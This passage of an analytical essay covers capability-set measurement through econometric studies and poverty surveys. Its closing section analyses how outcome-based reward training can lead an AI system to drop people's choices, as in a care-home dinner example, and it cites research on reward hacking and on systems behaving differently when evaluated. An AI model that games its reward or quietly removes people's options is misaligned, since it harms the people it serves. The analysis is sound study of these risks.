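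The study treats a distant clinic as one that the patient likes less but could still attend. That seems right for someone with a car. But a patient who can't drive and has no bus may be unable to reach a clinic twenty miles away, even if it would accept her, and Sen would say that she lacks the option. A researcher interested in capabilities therefore has to decide what counts as being able to attend before deciding which kind of shifter distance is.

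### Working without both shifters

Researchers often have no pair of shifters they can trust. Barseghyan and colleagues make a weaker assumption and accept bounds instead of exact answers. They mainly want to estimate preferences, but with one more assumption they also learn about the size of choice sets.

Barseghyan and colleagues study 111,890 American households that bought car insurance from one company. Each household picked one of five deductibles, the amount it would pay itself after an accident: $100, $200, $250, $500 or $1,000. A higher deductible means a cheaper policy. The company offered all five, but a sales agent may have quoted only some of them, or a household may have ruled some out without thinking about them. The researchers assume that every household considered at least three of the five and chose the best of those, but they assume nothing about which ones it considered.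 So the household's choice must be among its three favourites, because at most two better options can have been missing.

This is enough to put limits on how much the households disliked risk. A household with average risk aversion would pay between $62 and $307 more than the expected loss of $100 to avoid a one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000. This range is wide. Two models that specify exactly how choice sets form raise the lowest plausible figure to $115 and $211 respectively, but their extra precision comes from assumptions that might be wrong.

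To learn about choice sets, Barseghyan and colleagues also assume that the number of options a household considers is unrelated to its taste for risk, given its observed characteristics. They conclude that at least 76% of households considered fewer than all five deductibles. Much of the evidence comes from the 15.2% who chose $200. Raising the deductible from $100 to $200 lowered the price by the same amount as raising it from $200 to $250. A customer who would accept another $100 of risk for this saving should be even more willing to accept another $50 for it and choose $250, and one who wouldn't should stay at $100. Under the paper's assumptions about risk aversion, almost no one should choose $200 unless $100 or $250 is missing from the options they consider.

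Another explanation is that people chose badly. Some may have liked the sound of $200, for instance. The study rules this out by assuming that households pick the best option they consider, and the 76% is only as reliable as that assumption. The options a household considers also aren't quite the same as its capability set. A customer who overlooked the $250 deductible on a list in front of her could still have chosen it, but one whose agent never mentioned it is more like the hungry woman who hasn't heard of the charity.

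The method also helps little in the case Sen cares most about. Barseghyan and colleagues point out that if people may have only one option, and the researcher can't put an upper limit on how many do, the data are consistent with any preferences. The poor woman in Sen's example has only one option when it comes to eating. Assuming that everyone has several options would settle in advance the question the observer in the village is trying to answer.

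Another approach is to watch the same people for longer. Aguiar and Kashaev (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets*, use repeated choices to recover both choice sets and preferences. If a household alternates between two brands of cereal and never buys another, it probably chooses between only those two. A household that buys three brands probably has a larger choice set. The method needs at least three choices from each household, and the household's choice set must stay the same throughout.

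Ten brands can form 1,023 choice sets, far too many to distinguish from a few purchases. So Aguiar and Kashaev require either a long record or that only a small number of sets occur. The number is small, for example, if the sets are nested, so that each larger set contains all the smaller ones. They apply the method to American households' purchases of breakfast cereal, recorded roughly every week. They find that choice sets vary a good deal, and that ignoring this biases estimates of how buyers respond to prices.

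The assumptions are fairly reasonable for cereal but fit fasting less well, because the method assumes that people have some chance of picking each option in their choice set. In its basic form, it also assumes that one week's choice doesn't help predict the next once the researcher knows the household's choice set and recorded characteristics. A man who refuses food every day out of lifelong conviction violates this. After a hundred days without a midday meal, his record looks like that of someone who never has food at midday. If the poor woman can afford to eat on payday but not the day before, she may violate the assumption that choice sets stay the same.

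A researcher may also have some idea of people's choice sets without being sure of them. In *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved*, a purely theoretical paper, Epstein and Patel (2026) work out what she can conclude from this partial knowledge about people's preferences, or more generally the rules by which they choose. They point out that their theorem also works in reverse, so partial knowledge of preferences can put limits on choice sets.

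We can apply the reverse version to the village. Suppose the observer's best guess, from a similar village nearby, is that 75% of people who have food will eat during the fast. She trusts this guess for 90% of those people and assumes nothing about the other 10%. Then between 67.5% and 77.5% of people with food eat. Since 70% of the whole village eats, the share with food must be at least 70 ÷ 77.5, or about 90%, and could be as high as 100%. Without the guess, it could be as low as 70%. If she trusts the guess for only half of the people with food, the lower limit is 80%. The answer still depends on the guess, but she can see how much it changes with her confidence in it.

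### Women's freedom of movement in Italy

Most of these economists want to know about choice sets so that they can measure demand correctly. Dagsvik (2012), in *Making Sen's capability approach operational*, proposes using the same kind of model to study capabilities, with the capability set as the choice set. He calls it a random scale model. Each option j has a score made up of a fixed part, v<sub>j</sub>, and a random part for whatever the researcher can't observe, and the person takes the option with the highest score in her set C. In the most common version, the probability that she takes option j is

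P<sub>j</sub>(C) = exp(v<sub>j</sub>) / Σ exp(v<sub>k</sub>),

where the sum runs over all the options in C. If an option isn't in her set, she can't take it, however high its score would be.

Sen was sceptical of ordinary utility theory, partly because it requires people to rank everything consistently. Dagsvik replies that nobody can judge how well off people are without ranking functionings somehow, and that the random part of the model allows for some inconsistency. The random part also gives every extra option some chance of being chosen, so a larger set has a higher expected score. This is the insurance argument again, so the model leaves out any value that choosing has in itself.

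In *Estimating capabilities with random scale models*, Andreassen and Di Tommaso (2018) use this approach to estimate how many Italian women are free to go out and take part in activities. From a 2006 telephone survey about violence against women, they select 17,350 women aged 26 to 65 who had a partner, and count how many of eight activities each woman did, including driving, shopping, seeing friends, playing sport and going out in the evening. About 26% did no more than two, 20% did three and 54% did four or more.

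They assume that a woman has one of three capability sets: she can do at most two activities, at most three, or as many as she likes. The probability that she does four or more is then the probability that she is free to, multiplied by the probability that she would choose to if free. As in the village, neither probability can be worked out from the 54% alone.

Andreassen and Di Tommaso separate what a woman wants from what she can do by sorting the women's characteristics according to which of the two they affect. In their preferred version, her age and education affect only what she wants. Her health, whether she has a job and where she lives affect only what she can do, as do her partner's education, how violent he is and how much older he is than her.

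An estimated 24.9% of the women had a restricted capability set. If nobody were restricted, the share doing four or more activities would rise by 16.6 percentage points, to about 71%. The first figure is larger because some of the restricted women would do few activities even without the restriction, just as only 40 of the 60 villagers without food would eat during the fast if they had it.

| | Health and work affect what she can do | Health and work affect what she wants |
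|---|---|---|
| Can do at most two activities | 12.7% | 3.8% |
| Can do at most three activities | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| All restricted women | 24.9% | 23.4% |
| Rise in share doing four or more if nobody were restricted | 16.6 points | 15.4 points |

The second column shows what happens when Andreassen and Di Tommaso move health and work from one list to the other. The total hardly changes, which is encouraging. But the number of women in the most restricted group falls from 2,201 to 662, so the estimate of how *severely* women are restricted depends heavily on how they classify health and work. They acknowledge that choosing between the versions requires information or assumptions from outside the data.

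In both versions, a woman's education affects only what she wants. But the survey didn't record income, and according to the paper, education may partly stand in for it, since activities cost money. If a woman with little schooling stays at home because she can't afford the cinema, this will tend to appear in the model as a matter of taste. The survey also has no information about children, who can keep a parent at home however much she would like to go out.

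Violence is hard to interpret for a different reason. In the preferred version, women whose partners were physically or sexually violent were slightly less likely to be in the most restricted group. The authors warn against reading this as an effect of violence. A controlling partner may become violent because a woman goes out more. If so, the violence is partly a response to her freedom and doesn't reliably show what caused that freedom.

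The model's estimates also differ greatly between women. A healthy working woman in the north, with an educated partner slightly younger than she is, has about a 7% chance of being restricted if he is physically or sexually violent, because of the odd result just described. The chance is about 54% for a woman in the south who is in poor health, has no job, and has an older, less educated and psychologically abusive partner.

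### Comparing groups

Living in southern Italy lowers a woman's estimated chance of having the full capability set by about six percentage points. This estimate assumes that southern and northern women of the same age and education want similar things. If more southern than northern women preferred a life at home, the model would count that preference as a restriction. The model in effect uses region as an access shifter, although no woman in the study has moved from one region to the other.

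Robeyns and others use a simpler version of this reasoning to compare groups. One person may go without something because she doesn't want it, but if a group goes without it more often than other people do, and its members have the same preferences as everyone else, they must have had fewer opportunities. In a 2004 study of British survey data, which Andreassen and Di Tommaso summarise, Robeyns found that women did worse than men in leisure activities and in mobility, measured by access to a car or van. Both gaps grew with age. Women did better than men in social relations, such as meeting friends and talking to neighbours. Because Robeyns measured functionings, she needed a further assumption to draw conclusions about capabilities.

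Suppose 80% of the men in a town drive and 60% of the women do. Write a for the share of a group who are able to drive and w for the share of those able people who choose to. The share who drive is then a × w. If w is the same for both sexes,

a(women) / a(men) = 60 / 80 = 3/4.

At most 100% of the men are able to drive, so at most 75% of the women are. The observer now knows, without asking the women why they don't drive, that at least a quarter of them lack the option. The observer could not have learned this from the women's record alone.

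The result depends on w being the same. Imagine the village contains two religious communities and only one is fasting. At noon, 95% of the community that isn't fasting and 40% of the one that is are eating. An observer who assumed that their preferences were alike would conclude that more than half of the fasting community had no food. She would discover her mistake at sunset, when the fast ended and they ate. Studying larger groups doesn't help, because it averages out individual quirks but not a preference that most of the group shares.

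As with life expectancy, the assumption is fairly safe for something nearly everyone wants, such as being able to read, but it is less clear for seeing friends. By the same reasoning, Robeyns's result about social relations would mean that British men had fewer opportunities than women to see their friends. That may be true, but many people would rather say that men make less effort. Anyone who accepts the inference for cars but rejects it for friends needs evidence about what men and women want.

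Groups can also have different preferences because they had different options. A woman who grew up where women weren't allowed to drive may have no wish to learn, and may never apply for a licence even if the law changes. Her reluctance is real, and it would be wrong to assume that she wants to drive as much as her brother does, but the law probably contributed to it. If few women of her age learn to drive after the change and most of their daughters do, the ban probably helped to form the mothers' preferences, although the daughters may also have had cheaper cars and jobs further from home.

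## Asking people why

The observer in the village delivered food and waited for sunset without speaking to anyone, although most of the 300 people who weren't eating could have quickly told her why. Governments and UN agencies do ask people, and the wording of some of their questions separates fasting from starving.

### Going hungry for lack of money

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) measures access to food with the Food Insecurity Experience Scale, a set of eight yes-or-no questions listed in FAO's *Applying the Food Insecurity Experience Scale (FIES)*. Each concerns something that happened in the past 12 months "because of lack of money or other resources". The list begins with worrying about not having enough food and ends with going without eating for a whole day.

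The religious man could truthfully answer no to all eight questions, however long he fasted, while the poor woman would probably answer yes to most of them. FAO (2014) also explains what each question means, in case an interviewer overlooks the reason. For example, going a whole day without eating "does not mean dieting to lose weight or fasting for health or religious reasons". Every question in the US Department of Agriculture's (USDA) longer questionnaire also gives lack of resources as the reason, to exclude dieting and religious fasts.

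The wording matters most where fasting is common. In Niger, where most people are Muslims, translators described a whole day without eating as "not being possible to eat from sunrise to sunset", which is almost the same period as the daily Ramadan fast. If the question had not mentioned possibility or money, most healthy adults there would have had to answer yes.

According to annual UN estimates reported in UNICEF UK's *Global hunger levels ease for third consecutive year as regional disparities persist* (2026), 25.8% of the world's population, or about 2.1 billion people, were moderately or severely food insecure in 2025. This means that at times they had to compromise on the quality or quantity of their food. The share was 56.6% in Africa and 8.7% in Northern America and Europe.

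The agencies also estimate that 7.8% of people, about 645 million, were undernourished. FAO's *Frequently asked questions* explains that such estimates come from national figures for food supplies, consumption and energy needs, so they don't include people's reasons for going hungry. They can also miss people whom the eight questions identify, such as a family that gets enough calories by filling up on cheap food.

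FAO analyses the eight answers together, which limits the effect of misunderstandings. If the religious man ignores the words about money and says yes only to the last question, he scores one out of eight, which is unlikely to place him among the severely food insecure. FAO also warns that people may exaggerate if they expect aid, and advises agencies to use interviewers whom people don't associate with distributing it.

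Some critics think the answers are too subjective. AEI's *USDA Report Highlights Subjectivity of Food Insecurity Measure* points out that American racial and ethnic groups with similar incomes and education report very different rates of food insecurity. The think tank suggests that people in similar circumstances interpret the questions differently. That may be part of it, but two families with the same income can differ in savings, rent and relatives who could lend them money, so their access to food may be quite different. Frongillo's (2022) review of the evidence found such measures reliable and accurate, although answers to some questions depend on the context. The American data may soon be harder to check, because the USDA announced in September 2025 that it was ending its food insecurity survey, which it called redundant, according to CLASP (2025), an anti-poverty organisation.

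Physical limitations can also keep food out of reach. The National Academies, which advise the American government, count old or disabled people who have food but can't make use of it among those affected. An old woman with a good pension who can no longer cook could truthfully say that she had never gone hungry for lack of money, so a questionnaire that gives only this reason would miss her.

If the observer asked the 300 villagers who weren't eating whether they had gone without food because they lacked money, the 40 who were starving would say yes and the 240 who were fasting would say no. The other 20, the poor believers, are harder to classify. They had no food but would have fasted anyway, so their answers would depend on how they understood "because". The observer might therefore count between 40 and 60 people as going without food for lack of money. She can avoid the problem by asking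 separately whether they could get food and whether they wanted to eat.

| | Could you have had a meal? | Did you want one? | Did you go without because of a lack of money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fasting (240) | Yes | No | No |
| Starving (40) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Neither wanted nor could have a meal (20) | No | No | Unclear |

If everyone answers the first two questions correctly, she learns in an afternoon what she would otherwise have to learn from both the free food and the sunset.

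### Enforced lack

Joanna Mack and Stewart Lansley applied the same idea to possessions and activities in *Poor Britain* (1985), which was based on a survey of British households. As *Constraint and Opportunity* (Burchardt and Le Grand, 2002) describes, interviewers asked whether a household had various items, such as a car or a foreign holiday. If it lacked one, they asked whether this was by choice or because the household couldn't afford it. Poverty researchers call the second case an "enforced lack". Mack and Lansley counted people as poor if they had an enforced lack of at least three items that most of the public considered necessities.

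The European Union still uses this approach. Eurostat, its statistical office, counts people as severely deprived if they have an enforced lack of at least seven of thirteen items. Some items concern the household, such as keeping the home warm, and others concern the individual, such as having two pairs of shoes that fit or meeting friends for a drink or meal once a month.

The European questions don't all work the same way. Interviewers ask whether a household could afford a week's holiday, regardless of whether it wants one. For a car, they ask whether the household has one and, if not, whether that is because of the cost or for another reason. A couple who are too poor for either, but who dislike travelling and have never wanted to drive, would count as lacking the holiday but probably not the car. The holiday question measures whether people have the option, whereas the car question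 identifies only those who go without because of money.

"Something else" can also cover reasons other than taste. Burchardt and Le Grand cite the economist Anthony Atkinson's point that people may go without things because of where they live or discrimination. A woman who doesn't see her friends because the last bus leaves at six isn't staying at home by choice, but she can't give lack of money as the reason.

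### Who chooses not to work

Burchardt and Le Grand wanted to know how many British people without jobs had chosen not to work. They looked at both people's stated wishes and their circumstances, because they thought neither would settle the question alone. Their data came from a 1998–99 survey of working-age adults, in which 427 men and 764 women had no paid work. These included students, carers, early retirees and people with long-term illnesses as well as the unemployed.

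They first assumed all these people had chosen not to work, then looked for evidence of constraints. They used the characteristics of everyone in the survey to estimate each person's probability of having a job. Someone with a high probability but no job had apparently chosen not to work, since similar people were working.

The result depends heavily on which characteristics count as constraints. If only age, ethnicity and parents' occupations count, 35% of the men without jobs and 50% of the women had chosen not to work. When Burchardt and Le Grand also took account of health, education, work experience, local unemployment, housing and family, the figures fell to 20% for men and 25% for women. Treating education as a constraint is reasonable here, because a man of fifty can't go back and finish school, and the aim was to measure people's present options rather than to decide who was to blame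 for them.

They then started from the opposite assumption, that nobody had chosen to be out of work, and looked for evidence of choice. They counted full-time students as choosing. They also counted people who said they didn't want a job, unless they were disabled, mentally ill or caring for someone for at least 35 hours a week. By this method, 39% of the men had chosen not to work, about twice as many as by the first method.

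| Share of people without jobs | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Chose not to work by both methods | 8% | 13% |
| Chose not to work by their own account or because they were studying, but had a low chance of a job | 31% | 29% |
| Had a high chance of a job, but no clear sign of choosing not to work | 9% | 11% |
| Did not choose by either method | 52% | 47% |

So only about one in ten had clearly chosen to be out of work, and about half clearly had not. Burchardt and Le Grand suggest that people who had a high chance of a job but did not seem to have chosen their situation may have faced an obstacle the survey missed, exaggerated their wish to work, or been unlucky. Exaggeration doesn't seem to explain much, at least for the men, since 66% of the men in this group had looked for work in the past four weeks. Their average household income was also much lower, at £1,455 a month compared with £2,327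 for the men whom both methods classed as having chosen not to work.

Burchardt and Le Grand called a person's chance of working low if it was below the average for their sex. About 80% of the men had jobs, so even a man with a 75% chance would have counted as constrained. With a lower cut-off, more people would have counted as choosing by both methods. One in ten is therefore best read as the share for whom there is good evidence of choice, and the true share who chose could well be larger.

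### Asking about freedom directly

Family planning statistics have a similar problem. Officials often judge a programme by how many women use modern contraception, or by "unmet need", the share of women who want to avoid or delay pregnancy but use no contraception. In a talk, the public health researcher Senderowicz (2023) quoted a warning that unmet need does not show a woman's access to services or "her desire to use contraception", although the name suggests that it shows both.

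Senderowicz proposed measuring "contraceptive autonomy" instead, meaning that a woman can decide what she wants and then act on her decision. Her choice must be informed, so that she understands the methods, full, so that she has a real range of them to choose from, and free, so that nobody pressures her. A woman who meets all three conditions and uses no contraception counts as a success, while a woman with an implant does not if a nurse talked her into it or the clinic refuses to remove it. In terms of refined functionings, Senderowicz is trying to record the S in x/S, both for women who use contraception and for those who don't.

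*Measuring Contraceptive Autonomy at Two Sites in Burkina Faso* (2023) describes the first trial of the measure, a survey of 3,929 women of reproductive age. Senderowicz and colleagues concluded that researchers can measure autonomy across a population, but that many difficulties remain. They regard their questionnaire as a step towards a better tool.

One difficulty is deciding how to score the answers. According to EMERGE, a collection of survey measures, researchers can use an "all or nothing" formula or one that allows for "shades of gray". A woman who gives the right answer to nine out of ten questions fails under the first formula but scores well under the second.

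The number of questions also matters, and it varies between women because some questions apply only to those who use certain methods and others only to those who use none. If women had a 90% chance of passing each question and the answers were unrelated, about 59% would pass all five questions in a set of five, but only 35% would pass all ten in a set of ten. Under the strict formula, a group could therefore look less free just because its members had more questions to answer.

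The economist Paul Anand and his co-authors have tried to cover people's whole lives in this way. Schokkaert reports that they first searched existing household surveys for questions about what people could do, what they had access to and what obstacles they faced. They were guided by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of essential capabilities. In the British Household Panel Survey, the source of Burchardt and Le Grand's data, they found useful questions for some of her capabilities and none for others. For the capability to use one's senses, imagination and thought, the best measure they could find was how much education people had.

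Anand and his co-authors wrote their own questionnaire, with over 60 indicators covering many areas of life. Researchers have used it in national surveys in the UK and Argentina. They ask people about their opportunities, abilities and constraints one at a time. They don't ask them to list every option they have, which Schokkaert thinks is usually impossible.

This makes the survey practical, but it loses information about combinations. A mother might say, correctly, that she could take a full-time job and that she could look after her children herself, although she can't do both. Temperament can also affect the answers, since a cheerful person may see more opportunities than a gloomy one with the same options. Anand and his co-authors have dealt with this partly by collecting data on personality.

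Respondents may also struggle to separate what they could do from what they actually do. Someone with no friends, for example, may find it hard to say whether she could have some. In *Choices, capabilities, and unanswered questions*, Sampson discusses the ICECAP questionnaires, which health economists use to ask what people are able to have in their lives, such as love and friendship. He questions whether people can tell the value of being able to do something from the value of doing it, though he adds that some research suggests they understand the idea of capability.

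### No longer wanting what one can't have

The most serious objection to asking people what they want is that they may have stopped wanting what they can't have. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference. Sen warned in the 1980s that a hungry and homeless person may be quite contented if he has learned "to take pleasure in small mercies". He was criticising the use of happiness to measure well-being, but his point applies equally to surveys of enforced lack. Burchardt and Le Grand give the example of someone struggling to get by, who may find the idea of a second home so unrealistic that she says she doesn't want one, not that she can't afford it.

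People can stop wanting what they can't afford, whether it is a luxury such as a second home or a necessity such as a winter coat. Suppose that 40 out of 100 pensioners never go on holiday. Ten say they can't afford to and 30 say they don't want to. The rate of enforced lack counts only the first group, so it is 10%. But if all 30 in the second group stopped wanting holidays because they were poor, poverty keeps 40% of the pensioners at home. Their answers alone can't show where the true share lies between 10% and 40%.

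There is some evidence that this happens. In 2006 the Swedish sociologist Björn Halleröd published an article called *Sour Grapes*, after the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they must be sour. He found that older and poorer people were more likely than others to say they didn't want things they lacked. The result for poorer people is what we would expect if preferences adapt. It could also come from pride, since some people would rather say they don't want a holiday than tell a stranger they can't pay for one. The result for older people is more ambiguous, because many people of eighty, including rich people, want an evening out less than they did at thirty.

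Either way, researchers who take "I don't want it" at face value tend to understate deprivation among the poor and the old. They have several ways to reduce this error.

The best approach is to ask about access separately from desire, as the European question about holidays does. A pensioner who lost interest in the seaside years ago may still know that she couldn't pay for a week there. If 12 of the 30 pensioners who don't want a holiday say they couldn't afford one, then 22 of the 100 lack the option, and it doesn't matter why those 12 lost interest. Adaptive preferences are therefore a much smaller problem when finding out what options people have than when finding out which missing options they would have taken.

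Interviewers can also offer a wider range of reasons. In 2009 the British government began using new questions about deprivation among pensioners. A pensioner could say that she went without something because of her health, because she had nobody to do it with or because it was too much trouble. Officials counted all of these answers as signs of deprivation, but not the answer that she didn't want it. Offering these reasons probably also makes it easier for proud people to answer truthfully, because poor health is easier to admit to than a lack of money.

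Several indicators are better than one. Many people don't care for holidays, but a poor man who says he doesn't want a holiday, a warm coat, fresh fruit or visitors has probably given up on things he would once have liked. A monk might give the same answers, though, so this inference isn't certain either.

Finally, researchers can check answers against people's circumstances. To guard against adaptive preferences, Burchardt and Le Grand did not treat a disabled man's "no" as a free choice. Their comparison with similar people provides another check. Of the men they did count as choosing not to work, about four in five had a below-average chance of having a job. Some of these men were students, and others may have been telling the truth, but stated choices and poor prospects often went together. The drawback is that researchers who set aside people's answers will sometimes be wrong, because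 some disabled people really don't want a job.

Even perfect information about a person's wants and options wouldn't settle whether poverty holds them back if it has changed what they want. If a woman is too poor to travel and has lost all wish to as a result, poverty isn't what stops her now, but it has still kept her at home by changing what she wanted. Whether we count her as held back depends on whether we ask what she would do if she became rich tomorrow or what she would have done if she had never been poor. A survey can roughly answer the first question, but she may not know the answer to the second herself, because it is about a life she hasn't lived.

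People can also be wrong about their options without having adapted to anything. The hungry woman who hasn't heard of the charity round the corner will truthfully say that she went without food for lack of money, so an interviewer won't learn from her answer that there was a free meal nearby. A woman who has heard only of the pill may say that she chose her contraception freely. Senderowicz's questions about informed choice help here because an interviewer can find out which methods a woman knows about without asking her to judge how free she is. No questionnaire could detect the mistake made by Locke's man in the locked room. He would sincerely say that he could leave, and the interviewer would have to try the door to find out that he was wrong.

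## Why training on outcomes gives no signal about lost alternatives

The observer in the village could tell fasting from starving only by adding to her record of who ate, for example with a second count after sunset or a question about money. Developers who train AI systems often use only a record of outcomes. They choose a reward function, which scores each outcome, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the system to make whatever led to higher scores more likely.

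According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), developers build these scores from human ratings, ratings by other AI systems or automatic checks. A system is outcome-trained if its scores depend only on recorded results, not on the options those results came from.

### The indifference argument

A system's policy, π, is the rule by which it acts in each situation. Let P(b | π) be the probability that the policy leads to outcome b, where b is a plain description such as "ate fish". If the reward r(b) depends only on the outcome, the policy's expected score is

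J(π) = Σ P(b | π) × r(b),

where the sum runs over all the outcomes.

In this formula, the policy affects only the probabilities of the outcomes. Suppose one policy leaves people many options and another leaves them only one, but each outcome is equally likely under both. Their expected scores are then the same, so training does not favour either. The system could learn either policy, depending on where training began and on chance.

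This balance no longer holds if keeping options open takes extra resources and the score deducts an amount c for them. The policy that keeps options open then scores exactly c lower, and nothing else in the score makes up for it. Training therefore favours the policy that doesn't keep them open, even if c is tiny. This happens even if the system has no aim of restricting people.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the general formula for the expected reward of systems that act over many steps. Expected reward depends only on how often a policy takes each step from one situation to another, with later steps counting for less. If two policies have the same weighted frequency for every step, they therefore have the same expected reward, whatever the reward function is.

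The argument holds only if outcomes are described without the alternatives that were available. "Fish chosen from three dishes" mentions the alternatives, which makes it a refined functioning, and a reward function that took such descriptions as input could score the two policies differently.

### Three dishes or one

Suppose a care home uses an AI system to run dinner. The system earns 1 point if a resident gets the dish she likes best that evening and 0 if she doesn't, minus the cost of food and staff time. If it offers her three dishes, she always gets the one she likes best. This costs 0.08, so the score is 0.92. If it serves only the dish it predicts she would pick, it is right 95% of the time. This costs 0.01, so the average score is 0.94.

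Training will therefore favour the single dish. If a is the share of correct predictions, the single dish scores a − 0.01, which is more than 0.92 whenever a is above 0.93.

| Correct predictions | Score for one dish | Score for three dishes | Extra value of a choice needed to favour three dishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.89 | 0.92 | None |
| 93% | 0.92 | 0.92 | Anything above 0 |
| 95% | 0.94 | 0.92 | More than 0.02 |
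| 99% | 0.98 | 0.92 | More than 0.06 |
| 100% | 0.99 | 0.92 | More than 0.07 |

A system that predicts residents' preferences badly will keep offering a choice, because asking them gets more of them the right dish. As its predictions improve, this reason for offering a choice weakens. With perfect predictions, every resident gets her favourite under either policy, so the system chooses between the policies on cost alone.

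The home's managers may well think that being asked what you want for dinner is worth more than 0.02. But they can't put that value into r(b), because "ate fish" is the same outcome whether or not there was anything else to eat. They would have to score the choice set as well, with a reward of the form r(b, S). *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes an objective of roughly this kind. Inspired by Sen's approach, the objective scores people's ability to attain a wide range of possible goals.

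Suppose one resident fasts every Friday. Under the three-dish policy, someone brings him the menu and he declines. Once the system can predict this, nobody brings him the menu. He goes without food either way, and the outcome gets the same score. But he no longer has a meal to refuse, so n/S has become n/T.

The reward counts part of the value of having options. A resident whose tastes change will sometimes get the wrong dish, which lowers the score, so the score already reflects the insurance value that Kreps described. Someone who accepts elementary evaluation will probably think the system is right to stop offering a choice once its predictions are good enough. The example should worry only people who think having a choice is worth something beyond the chance of using it.

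Once residents stop choosing their dinners, the home can no longer tell from their choices which dish each resident likes best. It might instead count a dinner as a success if the resident eats it. If four in five residents who get the wrong dish eat it anyway, the recorded success rate is 99% and the single dish scores 0.98. The lack of fish then barely lowers the system's score, even for residents who wanted fish.

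### Rewards for what could happen

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study instructions about what is possible, which they call "modal" tasks. Their main example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". A robot can obey this without ever going back, so a record of where the robot went doesn't show whether it obeyed.

An ordinary reward in their model depends on the system's current situation and the action it takes. A modal reward also depends on the transition function, which gives the probability of each next situation after any action, including actions the system never takes.

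They prove that in any one known environment, some ordinary reward ranks all policies in the same order as the modal reward does, so an ordinary reward can sometimes protect options. However, no single ordinary reward matches the modal reward's ranking in every environment, unless the differences between environments never affected that ranking.

In the care home, a developer could list the situations in which a resident has a real choice and award points for them. Suppose she awards points whenever a resident has a menu card with three boxes to tick. In one home the kitchen cooks whatever the resident ticks, but in another it sends up stew regardless. The reward would protect the menu cards in both homes, although only residents of the first have a real choice. Skalse and Abate object that making such lists is laborious and requires detailed knowledge of the environment, whereas this kind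 of training is largely meant for environments that nobody has fully described.

Their result also depends on requiring the reward to rank *every* pair of policies correctly. They show that an ordinary reward can always make one particular policy come out best, though, provided that policy takes a fixed action in each situation. They defend the stricter requirement because training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, so the ranking of imperfect ones matters. This reason also holds in the care home, where a system that offers most residents two dishes should score higher than one that offers nobody a choice, even if both fall short of the ideal.

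The proof is short, and the distinction is probably the more useful contribution. Applying it to people takes a further step, because the main examples concern what the system could do, such as return to where it started. To score a resident's options, a developer needs to know what would happen if the resident, rather than the system, acted differently. A model that only predicts what she usually orders may not contain that information.

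### What a reward leaves out

Choice is one of many things that a reward function can omit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse such omissions in general in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but the reward covers only some of them. Resources are limited, and increasing any attribute uses up more resources.

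They prove that if the system's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the system could reduce an omitted attribute slightly, use the resources this frees to increase a rewarded one, and score higher. In the care home, staff could use any time they spend taking orders to do something that earns points instead.

One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's examples is close to a choice set. The designers of a website that recommends content care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they reward only the first two, which are easier to measure. The total value of all four rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same happens if they reward any other pair.

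The argument depends heavily on the assumption that every attribute uses up resources. That assumption fails if offering a choice helps with something the reward covers, as it does in the care home when predictions are less than 93% accurate. It also fails if keeping an option uses no resources.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also work out when the damage has no limit. Roughly, it has none if pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad, and if at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. At dinner the damage is limited because the number of dishes can't fall below one. The worst case could be much worse if the same system also managed residents' money, visitors and outings.

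The system in this model responds only to the reward. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) consider a system that responds partly to the reward and partly to what its designers want. They prove that it will still generally put too little effort into whatever the evaluation leaves out. Suppose a home has 100 minutes of staff time to divide between getting dishes right and giving residents a choice. Both matter equally, and the benefit of each grows with the square root of the time spent on it. The best division is 50 minutes each. If the system gives equal weight to its designers' aims and to a reward that covers only getting dishes right, it will spend 20 minutes on choice.

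This conclusion is milder than saying that choice disappears altogether, and it seems more realistic for systems that have had several kinds of training. How much choice remains depends on how far the system has adopted its designers' aims, which Wang and Huang propose estimating by comparing its behaviour with and without evaluation. They also argue that the gaps grow as systems get more tools, because tools interact. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and developers may not be able to check what each pair does.

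*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) concludes that a sufficiently capable system will do great harm by maximising its reward unless that reward specifies what people want in enormous detail. A rough reward can still be useful if the system's capabilities are limited enough. The care home is a mild version of this pattern, since residents keep their choices only while the system predicts badly.

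Optimising an imperfect measure doesn't always end badly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) distinguishes cases in which the real goal keeps improving, stops short of its best level or falls to its worst. The dinner example is probably one of the milder cases. If having a choice is worth 0.10 to a resident, three dishes are worth 1.02 and one perfectly predicted dish is worth 0.99, so she loses 0.03 a night when served only the predicted dish.

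### Mistaking a missing option for a preference

Some systems learn their reward function from people's choices. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines what goes wrong when such a system misidentifies the options people were choosing from. In one example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she hasn't noticed a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she considered both will infer that she prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

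The robot in their model uses much the same formula as Dagsvik for the probability that a person picks a given option from her choice set. Here, each option's score is its reward multiplied by a number β, and a higher β means that she picks better options more reliably. The robot infers the rewards from what she picks, which requires an assumption about her choice set.

Suppose a robot sees Sen's poor woman go without food, having started out thinking it equally likely that eating is worth 2 more to her than going without, or 2 less. If the robot assumes that she could have eaten, then with β = 1 the probability that she goes without is 12% in the first case and 88% in the second. After one day it will be 88% sure that she prefers not to eat, and after three such days more than 99% sure. If the robot knew that she had no food, her going without would be certain in either case, and it would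 learn nothing about what she wanted.

Freedman and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a grid with patches of lava and measured how much reward it lost under five classes of error about a person's choice set. The average loss was about zero in one class and 2.059 in the worst, in which the person lacked the best option and had options the robot didn't know about. The 2.059 average comes from only 24 cases and reflects a few very bad ones, since the median loss in every class was zero.

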